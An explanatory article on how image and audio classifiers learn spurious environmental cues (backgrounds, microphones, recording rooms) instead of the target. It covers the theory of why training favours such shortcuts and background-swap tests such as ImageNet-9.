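# How image and audio classifiers learn the recording environment instead of the target

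## How recording conditions become tied to labels

An image or audio classifier is a program that sorts recordings into classes, such as photographs into cows and camels, or voice samples into people with and without a lung disease. Developers train it by collecting recordings, attaching the right answer (the label) to each, and running a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The procedure can use any pattern in the pixels or sound samples that helps predict the labels. If most of the cows in the photographs stand on grass, a program that detects grass will get most cows right. In sound recordings, the pattern may be the hum of one room or the tone of one microphone. Classifiers that rely on such patterns score well on tests from the same collection but fail on recordings from elsewhere. Researchers have found them in animal recognition,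 chest radiology and the diagnosis of disease from speech.

The training set is the collection of labelled recordings from which a classifier learns. The test set is a separate collection that developers keep out of training and use to measure the result. A feature is any property of a recording that a classifier can compute and use, such as the colour of the lower half of a picture or the pitch of a voice. The target is what the label describes, such as the animal, the sound event or the disease in the voice. Everything else in the recording is context, including the background, light, room, device and stray objects. A core feature belongs to the target and stays linked to the label when the context changes, as a camel's hump does when the camel stands on grass. An environmental cue is part of the context but still helps predict the label.

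The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of right answers. Many classifiers give a score instead of an answer, and the usual measure for these is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy people score 0.7 and 0.2, the patient scores higher in three of the four possible patient-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

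### Where the ties come from

Context and label can come to go together in several ways:

- The classes come from different sites, times or devices. In a well-known set of chest X-rays, hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was and also in the metal token that technicians laid in the corner of the image, so the token helped to predict the diagnosis.
- Patients speak into a clinic's microphone, and healthy volunteers speak into their own phones at home.
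- The target has natural surroundings. Waterbirds spend much of their time on water.
- Photographers have habits. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reproduce a picture from it in which an angler poses with the catch.
- The protocol changes halfway. A project records its patients first, replaces a hissing microphone, and only then gets round to the healthy comparison group.

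*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, divides such ties by origin. The link between waterbirds and water is "world-induced" because it exists outside any dataset, and even a representative sample of bird photographs would contain it. The microphone in the clinic is "sampling-induced", a product of how somebody gathered the data. Better sampling can remove a sampling-induced tie, but a world-induced one will remain unless the collectors deliberately look for exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. However, a classifier that relies on water will still be right about most waterbirds after deployment, and its errors will fall on the exceptions.

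Recording conditions can also become tied to labels by chance. The other broad survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists sampling noise alongside selection bias and unbalanced groups, whereas Steinmann and colleagues exclude it by assumption. Chance matters mostly in small collections. If five ill and five healthy speakers are each assigned to one of two rooms by coin toss, there is about an 11% chance that the room will match the diagnosis, in one direction or the other, for at least eight of the ten. The chance of such a match for at least 80 of 100 speakers is about one in a billion. A small clinical dataset has many features that could match the diagnosis by chance, so some probably will. Enlarging the dataset fixes only this kind of tie, because systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out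 in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

Medical recordings need extra scrutiny because the clinic is a confounder, linked to both the label and the recording. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that microphones, rooms, preprocessing and collection protocols vary within clinical speech datasets and can create unintended correlations with the diagnosis. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports that patients and controls in Alzheimer's research are often recorded in different acoustic settings. This casts doubt on acoustic features but not on transcript analyses, because the room doesn't change the words spoken.

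The link between recording conditions and labels can also affect one comparison in a dataset but not another. *Comparator Loss* (2025), a study of speech-based health monitoring, uses recordings that speakers make themselves through a web platform. The healthy speakers are often health professionals demonstrating the service, and the paper acknowledges that their recordings came about differently from the patients'. It argues that this should hardly affect comparisons between patients with and without audible symptoms, because both groups' recordings come from the same service under comparable conditions.

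Recording conditions can become tied to labels without anyone planning it, and this is hard to rule out afterwards. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) looked for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in voice recordings and still found a signal after matching patients and controls by age. Device, microphone, room, gain or operator could account for that signal, since recruiting patients through clinics and controls through other channels can change the equipment, and matching by age does not correct for this. The released feature table did not allow a direct test. In one indirect check, the number of recordings separated the groups with an AUC of only 0.545. The study describes its indirect checks as reassuring but weak, which is fair, since groups with similar numbers of recordings may still have been recorded with different microphones.

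### Cows, camels and the random split

The field's standard example is a classifier for cows and camels. Bell and Wang trace it to 2018 work by Beery and colleagues, by way of a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. In an invented collection of 500 cows and 500 camels, 475 cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. One rule uses only the ground and labels anything on grass "cow" and anything on sand "camel". A second rule uses only the animal and mislabels one in twenty, whatever the ground.

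| Test set of 1,000 images | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Ground rule | Animal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same link as in training | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 95% |
| Ground and animal unrelated | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 95% |
| Link reversed | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 95% |

The first row is a matched test, which has the same recording conditions as the training data. The other two are shifted tests, which break or reverse the link between context and label. The two rules tie on the matched test. AUC does not distinguish them, because the ground rule also reaches 0.95 there (counting equal scores as half). Neither does per-class accuracy, which is 95% for both cows and camels. The difference appears only after sorting the images by both animal and ground. The ground rule is right on every cow on grass and wrong on every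 cow on sand, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and context where it does worst, is zero.

Most developers split their collection at random, training on perhaps 800 images and testing on the remaining 200. The split is meant to catch overfitting, where a program has in effect memorised its training examples and cannot handle new ones, and it does this well. But a random split puts cows on sand in both parts in about the same proportion. The 200 test images will contain about ten exceptions, and the ground rule will score about 95% again. Splitting the images again gives about the same score.

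Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard fully connected network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Because all three work on any image with this layout, testing on such images can't show which one the network learned. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers removed the link between position and class, which showed that it had learned to use position.

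The ten exceptions in the random test set contain the necessary evidence, but only if someone has noted the type of ground in each picture. If every patient was recorded with one microphone and every healthy person with another, the collection has no exceptions, and no way of splitting it will create any.

### A tie in the data, a shortcut in the model

A spurious correlation is a link between context and label that holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. Anyone with good records can find one before any model exists by counting how often each context occurs with each label. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on such a link. Data can contain a spurious correlation that no model uses.

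Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, produced both outcomes in one experiment. The task was to tell genuine human speech from machine-generated speech. In one condition, they altered the recordings of only one class, in both training and testing, so the alteration perfectly predicted the label. In another, they reversed the cue by altering one class in training and the other in testing. In a third, they altered both classes, but only in testing. They compared a neural network with an older statistical model, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). The alterations included white noise and mu-law coding, which compresses the range of loudness in a signal. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%.

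| What the researchers altered | Noise, network | Noise, GMM | Mu-law, network | Mu-law, GMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One class, the same in training and test | 0.01–0.2% | 0–0.01% | 1.6–2.0% | 0.4% |
| One class in training, the other in test | 99.8–99.95% | 99.98–99.99% | 1.6–2.3% | 79–82% |
| Both classes, in test only | 14.7% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

The mu-law columns show how the two models differ. The GMM used the coding as its cue, and its performance collapsed when the researchers reversed the tie between coding and label. The network had the same perfect cue in its training data, but its error stayed near 2% throughout. Error rates can miss a cue that shifts a model's scores without changing its decisions, though. When the researchers standardised the detection scores of a network from the same family and fitted a regression to them, they found that the mu-law tie shifted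 the scores by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Writers often blur this distinction. Sahidullah and colleagues themselves treat "shortcut learning", "Clever Hans effect", "confounder" and "spurious correlation" as different disciplines' names for one phenomenon. (Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of people around it.) *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes spurious correlations as occurring "when models rely on" inessential features, which makes them a behaviour of the model. Steinmann and colleagues ask that "confounder" keep its causal meaning, the common cause of two things, and object to using it for the cue itself.

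The surveys also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it connects the label with a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Relevance therefore depends on the developer's aim. If the aim were to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be irrelevant. The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* requires a one-to-many pattern, in which the same attribute appears with more than one class, as grass does with cows and a few camels. Steinmann and colleagues reply that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a perfect one can be. Their position is stronger, because the one-to-many definition excludes the two-microphone collection, where the correlation has no exceptions and the problem is about as bad as it can be.

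Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails on test data from a different distribution. Steinmann and colleagues define it by what the model relies on. The two definitions usually apply to the same models, but the first requires specifying which other distribution the rule should work on.

Statisticians have an older criterion, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom apply it. Bell and Wang examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious and found causal definitions in only 12 of them (4%). More often, papers said that the correlation failed to generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was unlike human judgement (18%), and some gave several reasons. The causal criterion would also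 exclude some useful cues. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite reliably even though neither causes the other.

### When the condition is merely new

A classifier can also fail in a new place because the core features are fainter there, rather than because a cue misled it. For example, fog may hide the animal, or traffic may drown out the voice.

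The noise columns in the table above show the difference between ordinary degradation and a learned shortcut. The network's error was 14.7% when noise appeared only at test time and in both classes alike, but above 99% when the same kind of noise marked one class in training and the other in testing. The difference is that the noise had predicted the label during training. The GMM shows the contrast more clearly. Unfamiliar noise raised its error to 52.6%, about the level of guessing, which is roughly where ordinary degradation stops. Reversing the link between noise and label raised the error to almost 100%, because the model kept predicting the class that the noise had marked in training. An error rate far above 50% on a two-class task is therefore a strong sign of a shortcut.

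Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the ground, let y be the label, and let p and q be the probabilities in training and in testing. For contexts that one can count, their two measures come to:

D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over contexts that occur in only one of the two sets

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over contexts that occur in both

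Diversity shift measures how much the contexts in the training and test sets differ, and correlation shift measures how much the link between context and label changes in the contexts they share. Both range from 0 to 1. In the reversed cow and camel test, grass and sand are as common as in training, so the diversity shift is 0. The share of cows among the images with grass drops from 95% to 5%, which gives a correlation shift of 0.9. If all the test animals were photographed on snow instead, the two sets would have no context in common, so the correlation shift would be 0 and the diversity shift would be 1.

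Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Change is Hard* using Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a label given a feature to how often the feature accompanies the label. In the training set, grass lies under 95% of the cows and 50% of all the animals. Seeing grass therefore multiplies the probability of "cow" by the ratio of these figures, 1.9, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95. A correlation is spurious when this ratio is large in training but not in testing. The ratio cannot be computed for snow, which is absent from the training set, so the classifier has to rely on core features.

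In practice the two failures overlap. Snow may make a pale camel harder to see, and it also removes the grass and sand that the ground rule depends on, so a drop in accuracy at a new site does not by itself show which failure caused it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. *OoD-Bench* compared ordinary training with algorithms designed to cope with changed conditions, and most of those algorithms beat it on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

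## Why training favours environmental cues

The label "cow" on a picture doesn't show which pixels it refers to. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* starts its explanation of shortcuts from this gap. A classifier can then learn to use an environmental cue for two reasons. The cue may carry information that the core features lack, so that using it is the best way to predict the training labels. Or the core features may be good enough, but the classifier uses the cue anyway because it is easier to learn. Sharper pictures of the animals would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

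### When the ground is the better evidence

Suppose the cow and camel classifier sees the animals imperfectly. It has a shape cue that is right 80% of the time, and the ground, which points to the right animal in 95% of the training images. Suppose also that, for a given animal, mistakes about shape have nothing to do with the ground. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding up the evidence as log-odds:

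score = ± ln(0.80/0.20) ± ln(0.95/0.05) = ± 1.39 ± 2.94

Each term is positive if the cue points to a cow and negative if it points to a camel, and a positive total means "cow". The ground has more than twice the weight of the shape, so it determines the answer for every image, while the shape affects only the classifier's confidence. A cow-shaped animal on sand scores 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, which gives a 17% probability of a cow.

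| Rule | Same link as in training | Ground and animal unrelated | Link reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule for the training data, shape right 80% of the time | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| That shape cue alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best rule for the training data, shape right 99% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% |

If the shape cue is right 99% of the time, its weight rises to ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and the classifier follows shape whenever the two cues disagree. Shape outweighs the ground once it is right more than 95% of the time, which is how reliable the ground is. Several weaker core features can also outweigh the ground together. Two independent shape cues that are each right 80% of the time contribute 2.77 when they agree, just short of the ground's 2.94, but three contribute 4.16. Anything that weakens the core features, such as distance, blur or a quiet voice, makes the classifier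 more likely to follow the context.

Routine tuning can also push a model towards environmental cues. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression on data where the label depends only on the core features, plus random noise. They measured reliance on the background by swapping in an unrelated object (a truck on a boat's blue background, say) and checking whether the output still followed the original label. With enough samples to determine the weights uniquely, ordinary regression has zero expected reliance on the background. Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest error on matched data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the background. A developer who tunes the penalty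 on a matched test therefore gets a better score, but also a model that relies to some extent on the background.

### Easy cues beat better ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The log-odds calculation uses only predictivity, so if a model relies on a cue more than that calculation warrants, something other than predictivity must be the cause.

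The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. A classifier should therefore follow the bird whenever a less predictive background conflicts with it. But as the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell steeply, far more than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on these birds recovered when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. In another experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both partly predicted the label. When the circle's size made it four times as available as the square, the network relied on it too much, even though the square was more predictive.

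Simplicity bias is an older idea that standard training finds simple rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it, so a feature that needs one piece is simpler than a feature that needs four. They joined pictures in pairs, a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so that either half gave the answer. Networks trained on these pairs used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%.

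*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes that learning one predictive feature can keep a network from learning others. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces a measure of error, the loss. With the usual loss, each image pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. At the start, an image of a cow on grass pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned that grass means a 95% chance of a cow, the push falls to 0.05, even though the network may not have learned anything about cows yet. In the paper's small example, longer training, a different optimiser and several kinds of regularisation failed to bring the neglected feature back. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the earlier paper's proof shows a strong feature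 weakening the final response to another feature, but does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

### A worked case: four kinds of picture

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because training also picks up a cue that is no simpler than the core feature and less reliable. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed this with an abstract version of the cow and camel problem. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature always equals y. The ground feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The model is a weighted sum, w_c × core + w_g × ground, and the loss is the average of exp(−y × score), a close relative of the standard one. Both weights start at zero and move continuously in the direction of steepest descent:

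dw_c/dt = p·exp(−w_c − w_g) + (1 − p)·exp(−w_c + w_g)

dw_g/dt = p·exp(−w_c − w_g) − (1 − p)·exp(−w_c + w_g)

The terms with p come from the typical pictures and the terms with 1 − p from the exceptions. At the start every exponential equals 1, so the core weight grows at rate 1 and the ground weight at rate 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for p = 0.95. The exact solution is:

w_c = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

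w_g = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

| Training time t | Core weight | Ground weight | Ground ÷ core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The ground weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), half the log-odds weight of 2.94 from the earlier calculation. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The ground weight therefore shrinks relative to the core weight as 1/ln t, and the ground would become irrelevant only in an infinitely long run. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same decay holds for a wider class of linear problems, and that it is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

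This model still labels all four kinds of picture correctly, because the core weight is always larger than the cue weight. It fails when the cue is sufficiently stronger at test time. At t = 100, a misleading ground about 2.7 times as strong as in training would outweigh the shape. If the cue is already stronger than the core feature in the training images, the model learns it faster at first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this: a linear model favours the cue when the cue's strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature. At p = 0.95, the ground needs to be only about 11% stronger than the shape.

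To see whether real networks behave this way, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced image set in which a planted cue matched the correct class in half the images. They then copied the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information about the classes, yet networks trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced set.

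### Margins and memorised exceptions

Training indefinitely removes the shortcut in the four-picture case, but with realistic data it can make the shortcut permanent. An example's margin is its score times its label, which measures how far it lies on the right side of the boundary. If a linear rule can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually moves towards the max-margin rule, the rule with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

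Training that favours small weights leads a classifier to use the environmental cue. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more images by their core features takes larger weights. The classifier can therefore have smaller weights if it uses the ground to separate most images and fits the core features only to the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the ground is coded as ±1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the ground lowers the margin of a typical image by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had a margin of 1.

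Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, produced the failure in an even simpler setting. Each of 1,000 training examples had 300 inputs. The first always equalled the label, ±1. The second, the cue, was ±10 and matched the label's sign 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. A linear model could have classified every example correctly using only the first input. The trained model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but under 40% when the researchers reversed the cue. It relied on the cue because the cue's values were larger. A weight of 0.1 on the cue gives a margin of 1, whereas the first input needs a weight of 1. The model then used the noise to fit the hundred or so exceptions, which doesn't help on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if exceptions make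 up less than a tenth of the data and both the cue's scale and the number of inputs are large enough.

In much of the earlier discussion, researchers had blamed overparameterisation, the use of models large enough to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that such models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the cow and camel collection, a model that uses the ground rule must memorise 50 of the 1,000 images. With a shape rule, it must memorise 200 if the rule is right 80% of the time, or 10 if it is right 99% of the time.

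Their experiments gave the exceptions extra weight in training so that each combination of label and context counted equally. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with being female, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group, and the widest ones exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had at least 42.4%. Average error fell as models grew. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size, so these results mean that large models cancel the benefit of reweighting, not that small models are safe. In simulations with groups of equal size, the largest models also had the lowest worst-group error.

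### Where the explanations conflict

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models have almost no availability bias. They also proved that an idealised linear network has none, but that networks with a common nonlinearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) have some. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose failing model was linear, but the difference is probably due to the data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments the classes overlap, so no linear rule separates them, and logistic regression has one best solution whose predictions don't depend on the scale of each input. Puli and colleagues' classes are separable, so many linear rules separate them perfectly, and the scale of the inputs determines which rule training approaches. The proof for ReLU networks is more convincing about the direction of the bias than about its size, because it relies on an approximation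 of the network and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to another of that proof's assumptions, that examples of the same kind hardly vary. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error on clusters of examples, such as cows on grass. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. When σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets 13 times the weight of one with 2.5%, but when σ² = 0.001, the two weights are within 4% of each other. Real photographs of cows on grass vary a great deal, so the common combinations dominate.

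The same paper disputes that margins are the main cause. Puli and colleagues proved that a rule with equal margins on all their training examples uses only the core feature, and they recommend losses that even out the margins. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on uneven margins leads to the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. Both results can hold because Puli and colleagues' core input is exactly ±1, which makes equal margins possible. When examples vary within a cluster, a linear rule generally can't achieve equal margins.

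The experiments of Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the margin argument. In their synthetic data, a boundary that used both the simple and the complex feature would have had a wider margin, but the trained networks learned the straight boundary with the narrow margin. Margin maximisation therefore explains shortcuts well in linear models, but it is a doubtful explanation for deep networks, where the speed of learning seems to matter more.

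### Why backgrounds and room noise are so available

The background usually takes up more of a recording than the target does. An animal may cover a fifth of a photograph, with ground and sky filling the rest. A cough lasts half a second, while the hum of the room runs through the whole clip. A model can average a steady cue over thousands of pixels or sound frames, so even a faint cue stands out from random variation.

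Context can also often be detected from simple statistics, such as an image's average colour. That average is a weighted sum of pixels, which the first layer of a network can compute, whereas recognising a camel's hump anywhere in the frame takes several layers that combine edges into outlines. Consistent with this, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites earlier findings that networks learn functions that vary slowly with the input before those that vary quickly, and that filtering the training images in ways that alter their surface statistics can badly reduce test accuracy.

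Training a very weak model is a direct way to check how easy a cue is to learn. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) coloured handwritten digits by class and trained both a deep network and a plain linear classifier on them. The deep network was right on 99.9% of coloured test digits and the linear classifier was only 2.9 percentage points behind, so the task hardly required depth. On ordinary digits, the deep network scored 38.4%. They also gave small photographs a texture that depended on the class. The deep network scored 88.0% with the texture and 41.4% without it, while a weak model scored 70.1% and 8.5%. In audio, *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark that pairs sound events with background sounds, reports that backgrounds already caused an accuracy gap at the first layer of the networks examined. The gap was larger at the final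 layer, so later processing had not filtered the background out.

Even a small cue can be highly available if it is bright and always in the same place, like the metal token in a chest X-ray. Dagaev and colleagues also planted a line of three coloured pixels in the corner of 30% of the training images. Networks relied on it heavily enough to do badly when its colour pointed to the wrong class.

### Architecture, scale and training settings

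It is unclear whether some kinds of network are less prone to shortcuts than others. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to four sets of small images, and the square's position indicated the class. Every network was nearly perfect with the square and much worse without it. Accuracy dropped most for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to relate them, and least for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Fully connected networks fell in between. This ranking might not hold for cues such as a background or a tint, because the cue here was a position, and a convolutional filter responds in the same way wherever a pattern occurs.

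Newer benchmarks vary the cue as well. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests a convolutional network and a vision transformer on a corner patch, a background tied to the class and a colour cast over the whole image, each at several strengths. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether the precision of a cue predicts reliance on it within each family of models, rather than searching for the best architecture. Its models include some pretrained on large collections of unlabelled or captioned images.

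Pretraining on ImageNet does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues saw the same effect of background availability in pretrained networks, and Lim and colleagues found that the labels a pretrained network actually learned on Waterbirds and CelebA were more available than the true labels. Bias also increased with the number of layers in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic tests, so depth alone does not help.

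Studies contradict each other on how the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) affects reliance on these cues. Suhail and Sethi report that a high rate increases reliance on the planted white square. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that high rates reduce the use of backgrounds and textures, with similar effects in networks trained on ImageNet. The results may differ because the white square was a perfect cue, so the training set had no exceptions (images where the cue does not match the label), while the 2025 paper links the benefit to the high loss that large steps produce on exceptions. Its ImageNet evidence is also indirect, because it comes from maps of which pixels influenced the output, not from a test with reversed backgrounds.

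Similarly, the strength of the cue affects which optimiser relies on it less. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates, on images of digits with a pixel that indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did, because SGD concentrated on the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon relied on it less.

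More training data can reduce or increase a network's reliance on environmental cues, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as compression, in which the best rule minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. Suppose one rule classifies images by the ground and another by the object's shape. If the ground rule is right 95% of the time, it needs about 0.29 bits of correction per image, while a shape rule that is right 99% of the time needs 0.08. If the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down, it gives the shorter total after roughly 4,900 images. A shape rule that is right only 80% of the time needs 0.72 bits per image, so it never gives the shorter total. In experiments on partly synthetic data, networks switched features in the order the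 theory predicts. The same reasoning applies to elaborate environmental cues, such as the detailed frequency response of a clinic's microphone, which a network might ignore in a small collection and learn in a large one.

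## Backgrounds in photographs of objects

A classifier that labels a photograph "fish" may be using the fish, the water or both. To find out which, researchers can separate the object from its background and test the classifier on each alone, then on new combinations of objects and backgrounds. If the classifier still outputs "fish" when the fish has been removed, it must be using the background. If it recognises a fish in water but not the same fish in a forest, either it needed the water or the forest led to a different label.

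### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-9. To build it, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. ImageNet supplies boxes that show roughly where the objects are, and a standard algorithm called GrabCut traced their outlines. The researchers then made several altered versions of the images:

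- Background only. They deleted everything in the box and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene, or painted it black. In another version they blacked out just the object, which leaves its silhouette.
- Object only, on black.
- Same-class background. They pasted the object onto the background of another image from its class, so a fish gets another fish's water.
- Random background. The new background comes from a class chosen at random.
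- Next-class background. The new background always comes from the next class on the list, so it consistently points to one wrong answer.

The researchers chose not to use a neural network to fill the holes in the images, because it might have learned to repair a picture of a flower by adding an insect.

The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random ones. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained either on ImageNet-9 or on a set with the same nine classes and about four times as many images.

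| Test images | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on the larger set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a next-class background | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Background only, hole filled in | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Background gap | 20.2 points | 14.3 points |

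Same-class backgrounds control for the effects of cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. These defects could confuse even a classifier that ignored the scene. But they affect a fish pasted onto another fish's background as much as a fish pasted into a forest, so the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds largely cancels them out. Without this control, the effect of backgrounds would look much bigger. The network trained on ImageNet-9 loses 32.4 points between unaltered images and random backgrounds, but it loses 12.2 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class.

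The gap may understate the effect of backgrounds. A background from the same class can still be wrong for the particular object, such as a coral reef behind a trout, and the subtraction removes any resulting loss of accuracy as if it were an artefact.

Accuracy was also about 9 points higher in both columns for objects on black backgrounds than for objects on random ones. A black background has no helpful context either, so the extra loss on random backgrounds suggests that those scenes pushed the network toward wrong answers.

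The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across five networks trained on the larger nine-class set, and from 6 to 14 points across five trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference. Training on finer classes might force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog can appear against the same background, but going from 9 classes to 144 narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on more images might also help, but adding images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. They left the cause unresolved. Of the changes to training they tried, only randomising the backgrounds shrank the gap more than training on all of ImageNet did.

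### What the headline figures mean

Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about an object's class. Networks trained on images with the object removed correctly labeled between 42% and 49% of unaltered photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the object, because the filled area where it was removed shows its size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on background-only images.

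For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network assign the object to the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These figures describe a worst case, relevant when someone chooses backgrounds to cause errors, because the researchers could try many backgrounds on each object and needed only one to work. Misleading backgrounds were much rarer in ordinary photographs. In only about 3% of the unaltered test images did the network misclassify an object that it recognised on a random background.

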